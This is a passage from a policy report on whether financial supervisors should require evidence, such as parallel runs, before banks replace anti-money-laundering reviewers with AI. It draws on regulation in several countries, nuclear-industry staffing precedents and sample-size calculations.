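| Challenge to the business | Risk staff raise a limit, or soften a test, for a client who has already broken it | Credit Suisse, from August 2020 |
| Internal audit | The same findings are still open at the next audit | TD, 2020 to 2021 |
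| Staffing | Departments stop asking for more people | HSBC, 2008 |

None of these signs proves that controls have weakened. A bank may raise a cut-off because testing showed that the old one produced useless alerts, and a department may stop asking for staff because it has enough. Such innocent explanations are less likely when several signs appear together, as they did at TD, where rules disappeared, tests stopped and audit findings stayed open during the same few years.

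Some signs of weakening also depend on staff whom a bank may be dismissing. After US Bank stopped testing below its cut-offs, it no longer had a figure for the cases it was missing. It could still have tracked a simpler measure, the number of months since anyone last tested each rule. Producing that number takes no analyst, and it rises every month that a rule goes untested.

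## What supervisors already require of firms that cut control staff

A bank in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom does not normally need its supervisor's permission to dismiss compliance staff. Supervisors in all three expect a bank to keep enough capable people to run its controls, but let it decide how many it needs. Some rules require a bank to assess a change before making it, or to tell its supervisor. These rules usually apply when the change involves a new system or a supplier's contract, so one bank may have to report a change that another can make without reporting it.

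Labour law usually requires firms to give notice of large layoffs, as the WARN Act does in the United States. That notice goes to employees and labour authorities, who have no reason to ask who will review compliance alerts after the cuts.

### AML programmes in the United States

Federal regulations require every US bank to have an AML programme with internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer, training and know-your-customer procedures. They don't set a ratio of analysts to alerts. A staff cut breaks the law only if the programme stops working, and by then the harm may have gone on for years, as it did at HSBC and TD.

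New York's rules are more specific. Part 504 of its financial regulator's rules covers state-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed money transmitters such as Block. These firms must fund their monitoring and have qualified staff to run it, review alerts and decide what to report. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year, so if a firm handed most of its alerts to AI, they would have to certify that the remaining staff were adequate.

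The federal requirements may soon change. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the agency's proposed rule of 7 April a fundamental reform of AML programmes. The OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), banks would have to allocate resources by risk and concentrate on higher-risk customers. Supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones.

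A bank could use the new rule to defend moving analysts away from low-risk customers, but it would have more trouble defending a cut across the whole department. FinCEN considers the compliance officer's access to resources critical, and examiners would still check whether a bank uses its resources in line with its risk assessment, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) notes.

The proposal would also make the use of innovative technology such as AI a mitigating factor in enforcement decisions, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A bank could therefore cite an AI system to justify employing fewer reviewers and later, if the cut went badly, cite the same system to argue for a smaller penalty. Bank regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before enforcement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. As of 2 December, the OCC (2026) had not listed a final version of its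 rule among the year's bulletins.

### Staffing standards for large US banks

The OCC comes closest to a staffing requirement in its "heightened standards", which it adopted in 2014 for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards say that business units, risk management and internal audit should each keep the staff they need to do their jobs. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* lists talent management among the areas covered, meaning recruitment, training and succession planning for people who make or influence important risk decisions. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem.

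A bank that had lost its experienced risk managers, as Credit Suisse had by 2020, would struggle to meet these standards even if its headcount had barely changed. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for the standards to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, as Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports. Under the proposal, the OCC could still hold a smaller bank to the standards if it judged the bank highly complex or unusually risky (OCC, 2025).

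TD's US banks, for example, would no longer be covered unless the OCC chose to keep covering them, because the cap on TD's US assets, about $434 billion, is well below the new threshold. The OCC proposed the change to concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest danger to the financial system, but a bank can launder a great deal of money without posing that kind of danger. This proposal was also missing from the OCC's list of final rules in early December.

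### Guidance on models leaves out generative AI

Banks use statistical models to score loans, customers and transactions. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced guidance on testing these models that dated from 2011. The new guidance discusses how to build, validate and monitor models, including those a bank buys, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the older guidance applied to anti-money-laundering software.

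The guidance also doesn't cover rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, which its definition of a model excludes. Many AML rules are of this kind, such as one that flags cash deposits above a fixed amount. If a bank uses fixed rules to produce alerts and a language model to close them, the guidance probably covers neither step. It would cover a statistical model that scores customers, like the one OCBC uses to find money mules, but not the language model that explains the scores to analysts.

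Even where the guidance applies, a bank can depart from it without automatically drawing criticism. Examiners will criticise poor model management only if it is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law (KPMG, 2026). The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still have to control their generative AI. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote in which the agencies leave the controls on excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. The agencies also promised to ask the industry for information about AI "in the near future", but the OCC's list of bulletins included no such request by early December.

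### What US examiners can do about a weak control

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners review the newer kinds of AI. The title is misleading because the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, following a recent presidential order. The framework covers ordinary business uses of AI, including payments, fraud detection and risk management.

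The OCC (2026) groups sixteen topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the possible consequences of an AI failure grow. A simple agent that can send payments may therefore need more control than an advanced one that only drafts memos. This principle suits alert review, where wrongly closing an alert can let money laundering continue for years.

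Several of the suggestions would address the failures in earlier AML cases. For example, a bank may monitor average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm, and test how it would keep operating if the AI failed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also describes two kinds of human oversight. In one, a person reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it. In the other, which needs far fewer people, a person monitors the system and can step in.

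But none of this binds banks. Examiners may use the framework, and banks need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). None of the framework's sixteen topics is devoted to staffing.

Meanwhile, examiners have less room to criticise. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a joint rule on when they can issue matters requiring attention, their private warnings to banks. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice is "unsafe or unsound" under the new test only if it departs from prudent standards and also has caused material harm to the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or threatens a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The test took effect on 2 November. The OCC (2026) said the definition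 would make examiners prioritise material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

An examiner who noticed a lapsed threshold test would have difficulty calling it unsafe under the new definition. Examiners can still issue a warning for a breach of banking law, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out, and the AML programme is a legal requirement. That option could narrow too, because the OCC has proposed separating "substantive" violations of law from "technical" ones, according to the release reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. A bank could argue that a missed test is only a technical violation.

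The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said in September that he was also limiting the number of days examiners spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). By contrast, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI that month (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the federal agencies to scrap their limits on examiners' criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

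### European Union

EU law is more explicit about control staff. The directive on bank supervision requires a risk management function with enough authority, stature and resources, and a bank cannot remove its head without the supervisory board's approval. In its 2021 guidelines on internal governance, the EBA adds that risk, compliance and audit functions should have enough qualified staff. It also expects risk managers to help evaluate material changes before the bank decides on them. National supervisors apply the guidelines or explain why they do not, so practice can differ between countries.

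Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank must assess the risks of each major change to the processes that its computer systems support. Replacing human reviewers with software looks like such a change. The bank must also inform its supervisor in good time when it plans to buy technology services that support a "critical or important" function. Such functions include those whose failure would seriously impair the bank's compliance with financial law, so AML review probably qualifies.

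The AI Act affects control work less than its reputation suggests. According to the European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025), the Act lists two uses in finance as high-risk: judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, and reviewing AML alerts is not on the list. The EU has moved to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, but the delay matters little for AML staff.

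The EU's new AML regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires firms to give their compliance functions adequate resources, "including staff and technology", so a bank can count software towards the total. It also allows AI to make decisions under certain conditions. A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to apply stricter or lighter checks. Closing an alert as harmless is not clearly one of these decisions. Firms will also have to notify their supervisor before an outside company starts doing AML tasks for them.

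The EBA compared the AI Act with existing banking law and concluded that it did not need new or revised guidelines, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The ECB's workshops suggest that banks have trouble with existing rules. About half of the 13 banks had introduced dedicated AI policies or committees, but the ECB found that risk, compliance and audit staff needed to do more to oversee AI. Standard Chartered, for one, plans to shrink those departments.

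### United Kingdom

British regulators rely heavily on personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named people are responsible for compliance, money laundering reporting, risk and internal audit. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that person, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A chief operating officer who cut a third of the anti-money-laundering reviewers because of a vendor's claims would therefore want test results to show that the decision was reasonable.

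The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the compliance function to have the necessary authority, resources and expertise, and the money laundering reporting officer to have sufficient resources. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed lightening the regime, partly by giving firms more time to seek approval for a replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. That would make vacancies like those in HSBC's compliance leadership easier to cover temporarily.

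A bank may have to report a staff cut in advance under its general duty to be open with regulators. Firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know, and the FCA's handbook gives the example of a proposed restructuring that could significantly affect a firm's risk profile or resources. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a similar rule. The bank first decides whether a change is significant, but the regulator may later disagree.

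Britain's guidance on models also covers more than the American version. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected any bank that calculates capital with its own models to manage the risks of all its models, and the regulator's definition of a model is broad enough to include AI. The guidance does not apply to smaller banks unless they have permission to calculate capital this way.

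The FCA has said it does not plan special rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must do to show they took reasonable steps. The guidance on reasonable steps would be the more useful to a manager deciding how many reviewers to keep.

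### Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong

Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks to assess how their business decisions and new technologies affect their operational risk. A bank must notify the regulator, APRA, within 20 business days of signing a contract for a service on which a critical operation depends. APRA's list of critical operations for banks includes payments and deposits but not anti-money-laundering review, so a bank would have to judge whether it must report a contract for AI reviewers.

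The Monetary Authority of Singapore's AML rules require banks to give compliance officers, and those who assist them, adequate resources. In November 2025 the authority consulted on AI risk management guidelines that would cover generative AI and agents. Hong Kong expects AML officers to have enough staff and technology. In 2024 its Monetary Authority asked banks to study using AI to monitor suspicious activity and to submit plans by March 2025. A Hong Kong bank could therefore say that it adopted AI at its regulator's urging, but the regulator did not ask for fewer staff.

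### How regulators answered the job cuts

In May 2026, days after Standard Chartered announced its cuts, Insurance Journal published interviews with two EBA officials. Ruta Merkeviciute, who heads the authority's digital finance work, said that people should check AI at many points along a chain of processes, not only at the end. She cited credit assessment as an example but said her concern extended to repetitive middle- and back-office work. The EBA had been meeting national supervisors to make sure banks provided enough oversight.

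Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that the technology to fully automate compliance tasks such as identity checks already existed, but that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". The two officials' statements are compatible but allow for very different numbers of staff, because checking at every stage takes a team, while a few people could monitor an automated process and intervene when something looks wrong. Neither official said how many people would be enough. From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human involvement when a bank accepts a customer, even if the technology could handle the process alone.

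Hong Kong's regulator asked Standard Chartered whether AI was a pretext for cutting staff. That question concerned only the bank's motive. A bank can sincerely believe that AI justifies the cuts and still have software that misses too much.

Other supervisors have asked mostly about technology. By June, US examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that US regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese models or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Staffing matters to those plans too, because people usually take over when software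 fails.

### If a bank replaces 30% of its AML reviewers

Suppose a bank that is not under any enforcement order cuts its AML reviewers from 100 to 70 and gives the rest of the work to an outside supplier's language model. The table lists the bank's duties to its financial supervisors.

| | Notify? | Assess first? | Seek approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Not about the cut, though the supplier's contract may need notice | No specific duty | No |
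| European Union | Yes, if the AI supports a critical or important function | Yes, if the change is major | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the effect on risk or resources could be significant | In practice, to show that senior managers took reasonable steps | No |

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 requires a bank to tell its regulator within 30 days when it contracts out clerical, bookkeeping or similar work. If AI review of alerts counts as such work, the regulator would learn the supplier's name and perhaps the service, but not that 30 people had left. An examiner might discover that at the next examination. In New York, the yearly certification would give a state-regulated firm another reason to check that the remaining 70 could handle the work.

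In the EU and the UK, the bank would probably have to assess the change, and might have to report it, before the staff left. A 30% cut to AML review is hard to describe as minor. But the bank would make most of the judgments itself, and no rule specifies how many missed cases would be too many.

If the bank instead ran an open model on its own computers, the EU duty to report a supplier's contract and the American notice requirement might not apply. In the EU, the bank would still have to assess the change. The British duty of openness would also still apply, since it depends on how the change affects the firm's risks and resources. The supervisor would have just as much reason to want to know, because the bank would still have cut the same 30 reviewers.

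A bank under a consent order has less freedom to cut control staff. If the order lets the regulator approve the bank's repair plan, the bank might have to persuade the regulator that the repairs would still work with fewer AML reviewers before cutting any. These conditions apply only to banks whose controls have already failed.

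## Whether supervisors should require evidence before AI replaces control staff

Supervisors in the United States, the EU and Britain have not said how well software must perform before a bank uses it to replace AML reviewers. They could require evidence in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Requirement | What the bank would do | When the supervisor could step in |
|---|---|---|
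| Disclosure | Report how many control staff it has cut, by function, and what AI now does | After the cut |
| Notification with a written assessment | Explain beforehand why the software and the remaining staff can do the work | Before the cut, if someone reads the notice in time |
| Parallel run | Have AI and staff handle the same cases separately, and keep the results for examiners | Whenever an examiner asks for the results |
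| Prior approval | Submit its evidence and wait for an answer | Before the cut |

### Who wants what

In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many jobs they had cut because of AI. The figures would help researchers count the cuts. But a bank could leave out any job cut it attributed to another cause, and the department would not learn whether anyone was still reviewing the bank's compliance alerts.

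Unions have come closest to demanding evidence. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance union Finansforbundet, told Insurance Journal that the union saw no correlation between Nordea's planned cuts and what AI can do. Nordea is under growing pressure to prove that the cuts are viable, but the unions are pressing the bank and have not proposed a rule for supervisors to enforce. In 2024 Europe's banks and unions agreed to keep humans "at the center of work organization", which is too general to settle whether a particular cut is safe.

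Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation warned that Europe's tighter oversight of AI could leave its banks with higher costs, but added that nobody in Europe wanted "no rules at all".

Supervisors disagree. Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority wants people to check AI at several points in a process. She also said that more complex models need more human control, so that a bank can explain the results to its regulator. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants regulators to treat low-risk uses of AI more lightly (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, thinks examiners already have the tools they need (Harker, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

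US regulators have also suggested that AI changes too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replied that banks must still face the risks. Rapid change is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build or test a particular kind of model, but a weaker one against asking how many suspicious cases a bank misses, because that question applies whatever software the bank uses.

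No supervisor, legislator or union appears to have proposed requiring financial firms to run AI in parallel with control staff, or to get approval, before cutting those staff. The closest precedents come from industries where a bad staffing decision can kill people.

### How nuclear regulators judge staff cuts

Licence condition 36, which is part of every nuclear site licence in Britain, requires the operator to keep enough people and money to run the site safely and to control any organisational change that may affect safety. The operator must classify these changes by their importance to safety and document why each one is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

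ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, sets out four example categories of change. Category 1 includes large-scale downsizing of a function that matters to nuclear safety, which the operator may not begin until ONR agrees. Category 2 includes a significant reduction in a team with safety duties. For these changes, the operator gives at least 20 working days' notice and can go ahead unless ONR asks to review the plan. Smaller changes go into a register that inspectors sample.

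The operator has to classify a change by the harm it could do if managers planned or carried it out badly, without counting any safeguards they intend to add. Under a similar rule, a bank could not put a deep cut in a lower category by promising to check the AI's work afterwards, or by splitting the cut into ten small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". ONR also treats long-standing vacancies as a reason to assess the risks, so a similar rule for banks would cover a hiring freeze like HSBC's in 2007.

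To judge a staff cut, an inspector needs to know how many people the site required before it. ONR expects each operator to keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills that safety depends on, and to justify it instead of assuming that the present staffing is right. ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide updated in April 2026, asks inspectors to confirm that the people in those posts can realistically do the work. It also lists headcount cuts that don't match the work as one sign that an operator may be neglecting safety.

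It is hard to tell how well the condition works. ONR expects to use its power to halt a change only rarely, which could mean that operators plan their cuts carefully because they know ONR will look, or that ONR agrees too easily. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare to compare accident rates with and without the condition. The process at least seems workable, since the industry publishes its own advice on it, most recently in the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025).

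#### Reorganisation at chemical plants

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a less strict approach at other hazardous sites. In 1992 fires killed five people at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford while workers were cleaning a vessel. The company had recently reorganised, and inexperienced team leaders had arranged the job under an overworked manager.

HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, published in 2003, advises companies to list every task each person does, trace who will do it after the change, and test whether the new organisation could handle foreseeable emergencies. It also advises them to start measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs before the change, to have a baseline. HSE recommends a review six months to a year afterwards, because the effects can be slow to appear, and wants managers to be ready to reverse the decision.

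Listing the tasks would be especially useful in a bank, because closing alerts is only part of an AML analyst's job. Analysts also notice when a monitoring rule no longer makes sense, and remember customers from earlier cases. AI that closes alerts well may not do either.

HSE's advice is not compulsory, although operators of the most dangerous onshore sites must revise their safety reports when a reorganisation could significantly affect major accident risks. The fire is good evidence that a reorganisation can weaken safety without managers noticing, but it doesn't show that the advice prevents such accidents.

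#### Half the crew in an American control room

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set minimum numbers of licensed operators for each shift, in a rule published in 1983. A plant with more automation can ask for an exemption, and the NRC has approved a smaller crew on that basis.

The NRC's 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* sets out an 11-step review. The most important step is a performance test of the proposed staffing. Examples of passing standards are that no task takes more than 10% longer than normal and that operators omit no action. Reviewers also check that operators have neither too much nor too little to do.

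NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted to run up to 12 of them from one control room and first planned for six operators. In August 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each completed three difficult simulator scenarios over two weeks, one of which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) audited. NuScale then tested two crews of three on different scenarios. Both crews met every criterion, and the NRC's staff concluded that three operators could run the plant safely.

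The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the NRC, agreed. It noted in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that the decision could set a strong precedent. But it wanted extra engineering expertise on hand during the first start-up, until operators had more experience. It also warned that operators might trust the computerised controls too much, and recommended drills in which the controls partly failed in confusing ways.

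NuScale tested the smaller crew working with the automation. A bank that tested only its software would learn how often the AI wrongly closes an alert, but not whether 60 analysts could handle the remaining alerts in a busy month or notice when the software was failing.

The comparison is limited because NuScale's reactors are designed to stay safe for 72 hours without operator action, while AML review has no equivalent safeguard. If AI wrongly closes an alert and nobody reviews it again, the laundering continues.

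The NRC has since moved further from fixed headcounts. Under its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), companies that use a new licensing route propose their own minimum staffing and justify it with evidence. The NRC still reviews the plan before approving it. A bank supervisor could do the same without deciding how many analysts every bank needs.

### Precedents in finance

Banks already have to show that some of their software works. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold. In the United States, large banks first had to run the new calculation alongside the old one for at least four consecutive quarters, and their regulator had to find the results satisfactory. For models of trading losses, testing continues after approval. The bank compares the model's predictions with its results over about 250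 trading days, and if losses exceed the predictions too often, it must hold more capital.

Supervisors missed many faults when they approved these models. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' approved models understated how many borrowers would default. Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB re-examined models already in use at 65 banks. Its corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, on which their capital requirements depend.

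The banks had a reason to underestimate the risk, since a lower estimate let them hold less capital. A bank that wants to cut staff has a similar reason to underestimate how many cases its AI misses. The ECB found the faults by re-examining the models years later, so supervisors should treat repeated tests as at least as important as the first approval.

Banks have to provide much less in outsourcing notices, and can submit some of them after signing the contract. Nobody appears to have measured whether these notices prevent failures, but they help supervisors see how many banks depend on the same supplier. That would be useful if one AI model missed the same kinds of problems at all of them.

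### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test is to re-check a random sample of the alerts that AI has closed. If the share of wrong closures is p, the chance of finding no mistakes in a sample of n closures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a reviewer finds no mistakes in n closures, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

If a reviewer checks 600 closures and finds no mistakes, the bank can say that fewer than 0.5% of closures are wrong. With 3,000 such checks, it can say fewer than 0.1%. If the reviewer finds one mistake, the bank needs about 950 checks to support the 0.5% figure. An analyst who reviews 110 alerts a month would need five and a half months for 600 checks and more than two years for 3,000.

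By the same reasoning, NuScale's six runs without a failure (two crews, three scenarios each) rule out only failure rates above about 39%. The NRC therefore relied far more on the plant's design and the difficulty of the scenarios than on the number of tests.

AI can have a low error rate on the alerts it closes and still miss a large share of suspicious cases. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 are truly suspicious, and AI closes 5,000 of them. If 0.5% of those closures are wrong, the AI misses 25 suspicious cases a month, or more than 6% of the 400. A supervisor would need to know the share of suspicious cases missed, and whether staff would have missed fewer.

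#### Comparing AI with staff

It takes many more cases to compare AI with staff. Suppose that the staff miss 4% of suspicious cases, and the bank wants to show that AI misses at most one percentage point more. It accepts a 5% chance of approving an AI that is exactly one point worse. It also wants an 80% chance of approving an AI that is as good as the staff. If AI and staff each handle a separate set of cases, the number of truly suspicious cases in each set is:

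n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 4,750

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The bank would need about 9,500 suspicious cases in total, which would take about two years at 400 a month.

A parallel run on the same cases needs fewer, partly because each case tests both the AI and the staff. Cases that both catch or both miss also make no difference to the comparison, so only the cases that one of them misses matter. If d is the share of such cases, the formula becomes:

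n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ 0.01²

| Overlap between the AI's and the staff's mistakes | Suspicious cases needed | Time at 400 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of cases | 9,500 in total | 24 months |
| Same cases, mistakes unrelated | 4,750 | 12 months |
| Same cases, half of the mistakes shared | 2,470 | 6 months |

Having AI and staff review the same cases also saves work for senior investigators, because to find out which misses more, they only have to settle the cases on which the two disagree. They would still need to check a sample of the cases that both closed to find the mistakes that AI and staff have in common.

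Supervisors have to judge how many extra missed cases to accept, because statistics cannot settle that. At this bank, a margin of one percentage point would allow four more missed cases a month. Cutting the margin to half a point would quadruple the number of cases needed for the test, to almost 10,000 even if half the mistakes were shared.

Because AI may miss one type of case every time, a bank could also test each known type of laundering separately. If AI catches all of 60 examples of one type, the bank can be fairly confident that AI misses fewer than 5% of such cases. For rare types, the bank could use old cases or invent some. But comparing AI with the staff on old cases alone would favor the staff, because the bank mostly knows about cases that its staff caught.

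### What the bank should have on file

A bank could keep its evidence in one file, which it would complete before the first reviewer left.

| Item | What the file would contain |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | The share of suspicious cases the present staff miss, measured on the same cases as the AI |
| Missed cases | Every suspicious case the AI is known to have closed, with the likely reason |
| Hard and new cases | Separate results for rare types, recent criminal methods and customers with incomplete records |
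| Spare reviewers | The number of staff needed if the AI closes fewer alerts than planned, or stops working |
| Means to restore staff | Who could return or transfer in, how quickly, and which results would trigger it |
| Monitoring after the cut | Regular random checks of closed alerts, the workload of the remaining staff, and a new test whenever the model or its instructions change |

Many banks would have trouble with the human baseline, because they have never measured how many cases their staff miss. They have to measure this before the cut, as HSE recommends for hazardous sites, because nobody can assess the reviewers' performance after they have left.

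The number of spare reviewers a bank needs depends on how far the AI might fall short of expectations. A bank might plan for 60 analysts because it expects AI to close half of its 10,000 monthly alerts. If AI closed only 30%, and each analyst got through 88 of the harder alerts that remained, the bank would need 80 analysts. It could keep the extra 20 until AI had closed half the alerts for several months in a row.

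ONR suggests that where the consequences could be serious, an operator should keep the ability to reverse a change for a suitable period. A bank could do this by cutting staff in stages and agreeing in advance on a result that would stop the next stage. For example, if it found more than three wrong closures in a month's sample of 600, it could pause the cuts and put staff back on the kinds of alert involved. A trigger that managers choose before they see the results is harder to dismiss. The penalty for bad trading-loss models is similar in that it applies automatically.

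Banks take about eight months on average to discover a processing error, so a bank that finishes its cuts in three months will know very little about their effects. HSE's interval of six months to a year before a review is a reasonable minimum for the last stage.

A bank could hide some known suspicious cases among the closed alerts to keep the people doing the random checks attentive. This would be equivalent to the partial-failure drills that NuScale's reviewers wanted.

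### The objections

#### Delay and cost

During a parallel run, a bank pays for both the software and the staff. If it plans to cut 40 reviewers, a six-month run costs it 20 annual salaries, or half of the first year's saving. Bigger margins of safety would cost more. Nuclear regulation is a warning against excessive caution. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, a recent British review heavily criticised the industry's approach to risk as overly cautious and wanted operators to simplify the documents that justify their safety.

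A supervisor can avoid much of the harm of waiting for evidence by delaying only the staff cut. The bank could start using the AI at once to read alerts that staff had no time for. Customers would benefit from better monitoring during the test, and the bank would lose only some months of savings. If the AI were as good as the staff, the bank would get those savings every year afterwards.

The cost of parallel runs is harder to justify for minor work. Bowman's case for lighter supervision of low-risk AI is a good reason to exempt software that drafts meeting minutes, for example, and to keep parallel runs for work in which mistakes stay hidden, such as alert review.

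#### Small banks

A small bank might see only 20 truly suspicious cases a month. It would need ten years to collect 2,470 of them. If it allowed AI to miss up to three percentage points more cases than the staff do, it would need about 275 cases, which would still take 14 months.

Small banks could instead pool their results, since many of them buy the same software. The supplier could run the large test once, and each bank could check a few hundred of its own closures to make sure the software worked on its customers. ONR similarly accepts a simpler process at less hazardous sites but still requires a risk assessment. State regulators, who supervise most US banks, have already sorted AI uses into risk tiers for their examiners, as Pape reported, so they have a starting point for deciding which small banks need to do more.

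#### Nobody tests human teams this way

Banks reorganise compliance departments, move work to cheaper countries and replace experienced analysts with new ones without proving that the new team misses no more cases. It seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard. One argument for doing so is that a single model's mistakes repeat across every case it handles, whereas a careless analyst affects only their own cases. That is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring cases in which a bank cuts staff without replacing them.

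It would be fairer to base the requirement on the size of the cut, whatever the reason for it, as licence condition 36 does. A bank that cut 30% of its AML reviewers would have to show that its new arrangement worked, whether it replaced them with AI, an outside contractor or nothing. Supervisors would not have to decide whether AI was the real reason for the cut, and a bank could not avoid the rule by leaving AI out of its announcement. The rule would also have applied to HSBC's freeze and TD's flat budget if it counted unfilled posts and growth in workload.

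#### Paper compliance

A bank could produce a polished written assessment that proves very little, because such assessments consist mostly of the bank's own arguments. TD repeatedly told the OCC that new monitoring rules were in development but never introduced them, and an employee at US Bank left the real reason for a decision out of the minutes.

The results of a parallel run are harder to fake if the bank keeps a record of every case, including both decisions and when each was made. An examiner can then check a random sample. Suppose a bank claims that 0.1% of its AI's closures are wrong, and the true figure is 2%. An examiner who checked 150 closures would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the bank's claim were true, the chance would be about 14%, so finding a mistake would be a good reason to check more. The examiner would have to choose the sample, because the bank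 could leave out unfavorable cases.

#### Supervisors are short of staff too

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC are all shrinking. Ryan (2026) argued in *The oversight gap* that financial firms' leaders therefore have to act as technical auditors themselves. If an agency with too few examiners had to approve every firm's staff cuts, it would either hold up good plans for months or approve bad ones without reading them. Approval might also make matters worse, since a bank could point to it after a failure.

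This is the best argument for a parallel run with results kept on file rather than prior approval for everyone. Checking 150 closures takes one experienced reviewer about six weeks, and a supervisor could do it only at some banks. The supervisor could reserve prior approval for the deepest cuts and for banks whose controls have already failed, as ONR expects few changes to fall into its top category. For other large cuts, the bank could go ahead if it heard nothing within a notice period like ONR's 20 working days.

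Examiners also need the power to act on what they find. Recent US limits on examiners' criticism could leave an examiner with good evidence that a bank's AI misses too much but no easy way to make the bank respond.

#### Protecting bad manual controls

An evidence requirement could keep a poor system in place by requiring tests of its replacement even if the existing system was never tested. For example, it would have been a mistake to preserve HSBC's arrangement of four wire-transfer analysts with three minutes for each alert.

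A parallel run would make an overworked control department easier to replace, because the comparison would show how much the staff were missing. It could make replacement too easy. If the staff miss 40% of suspicious cases, an AI that misses 41% could pass the test, and the bank could then dismiss people who might have caught some of what the AI missed. The supervisor should therefore check the AI's miss rate as well as how it compares with the staff's. If both rates are high, the bank should fix the controls before it counts any savings.
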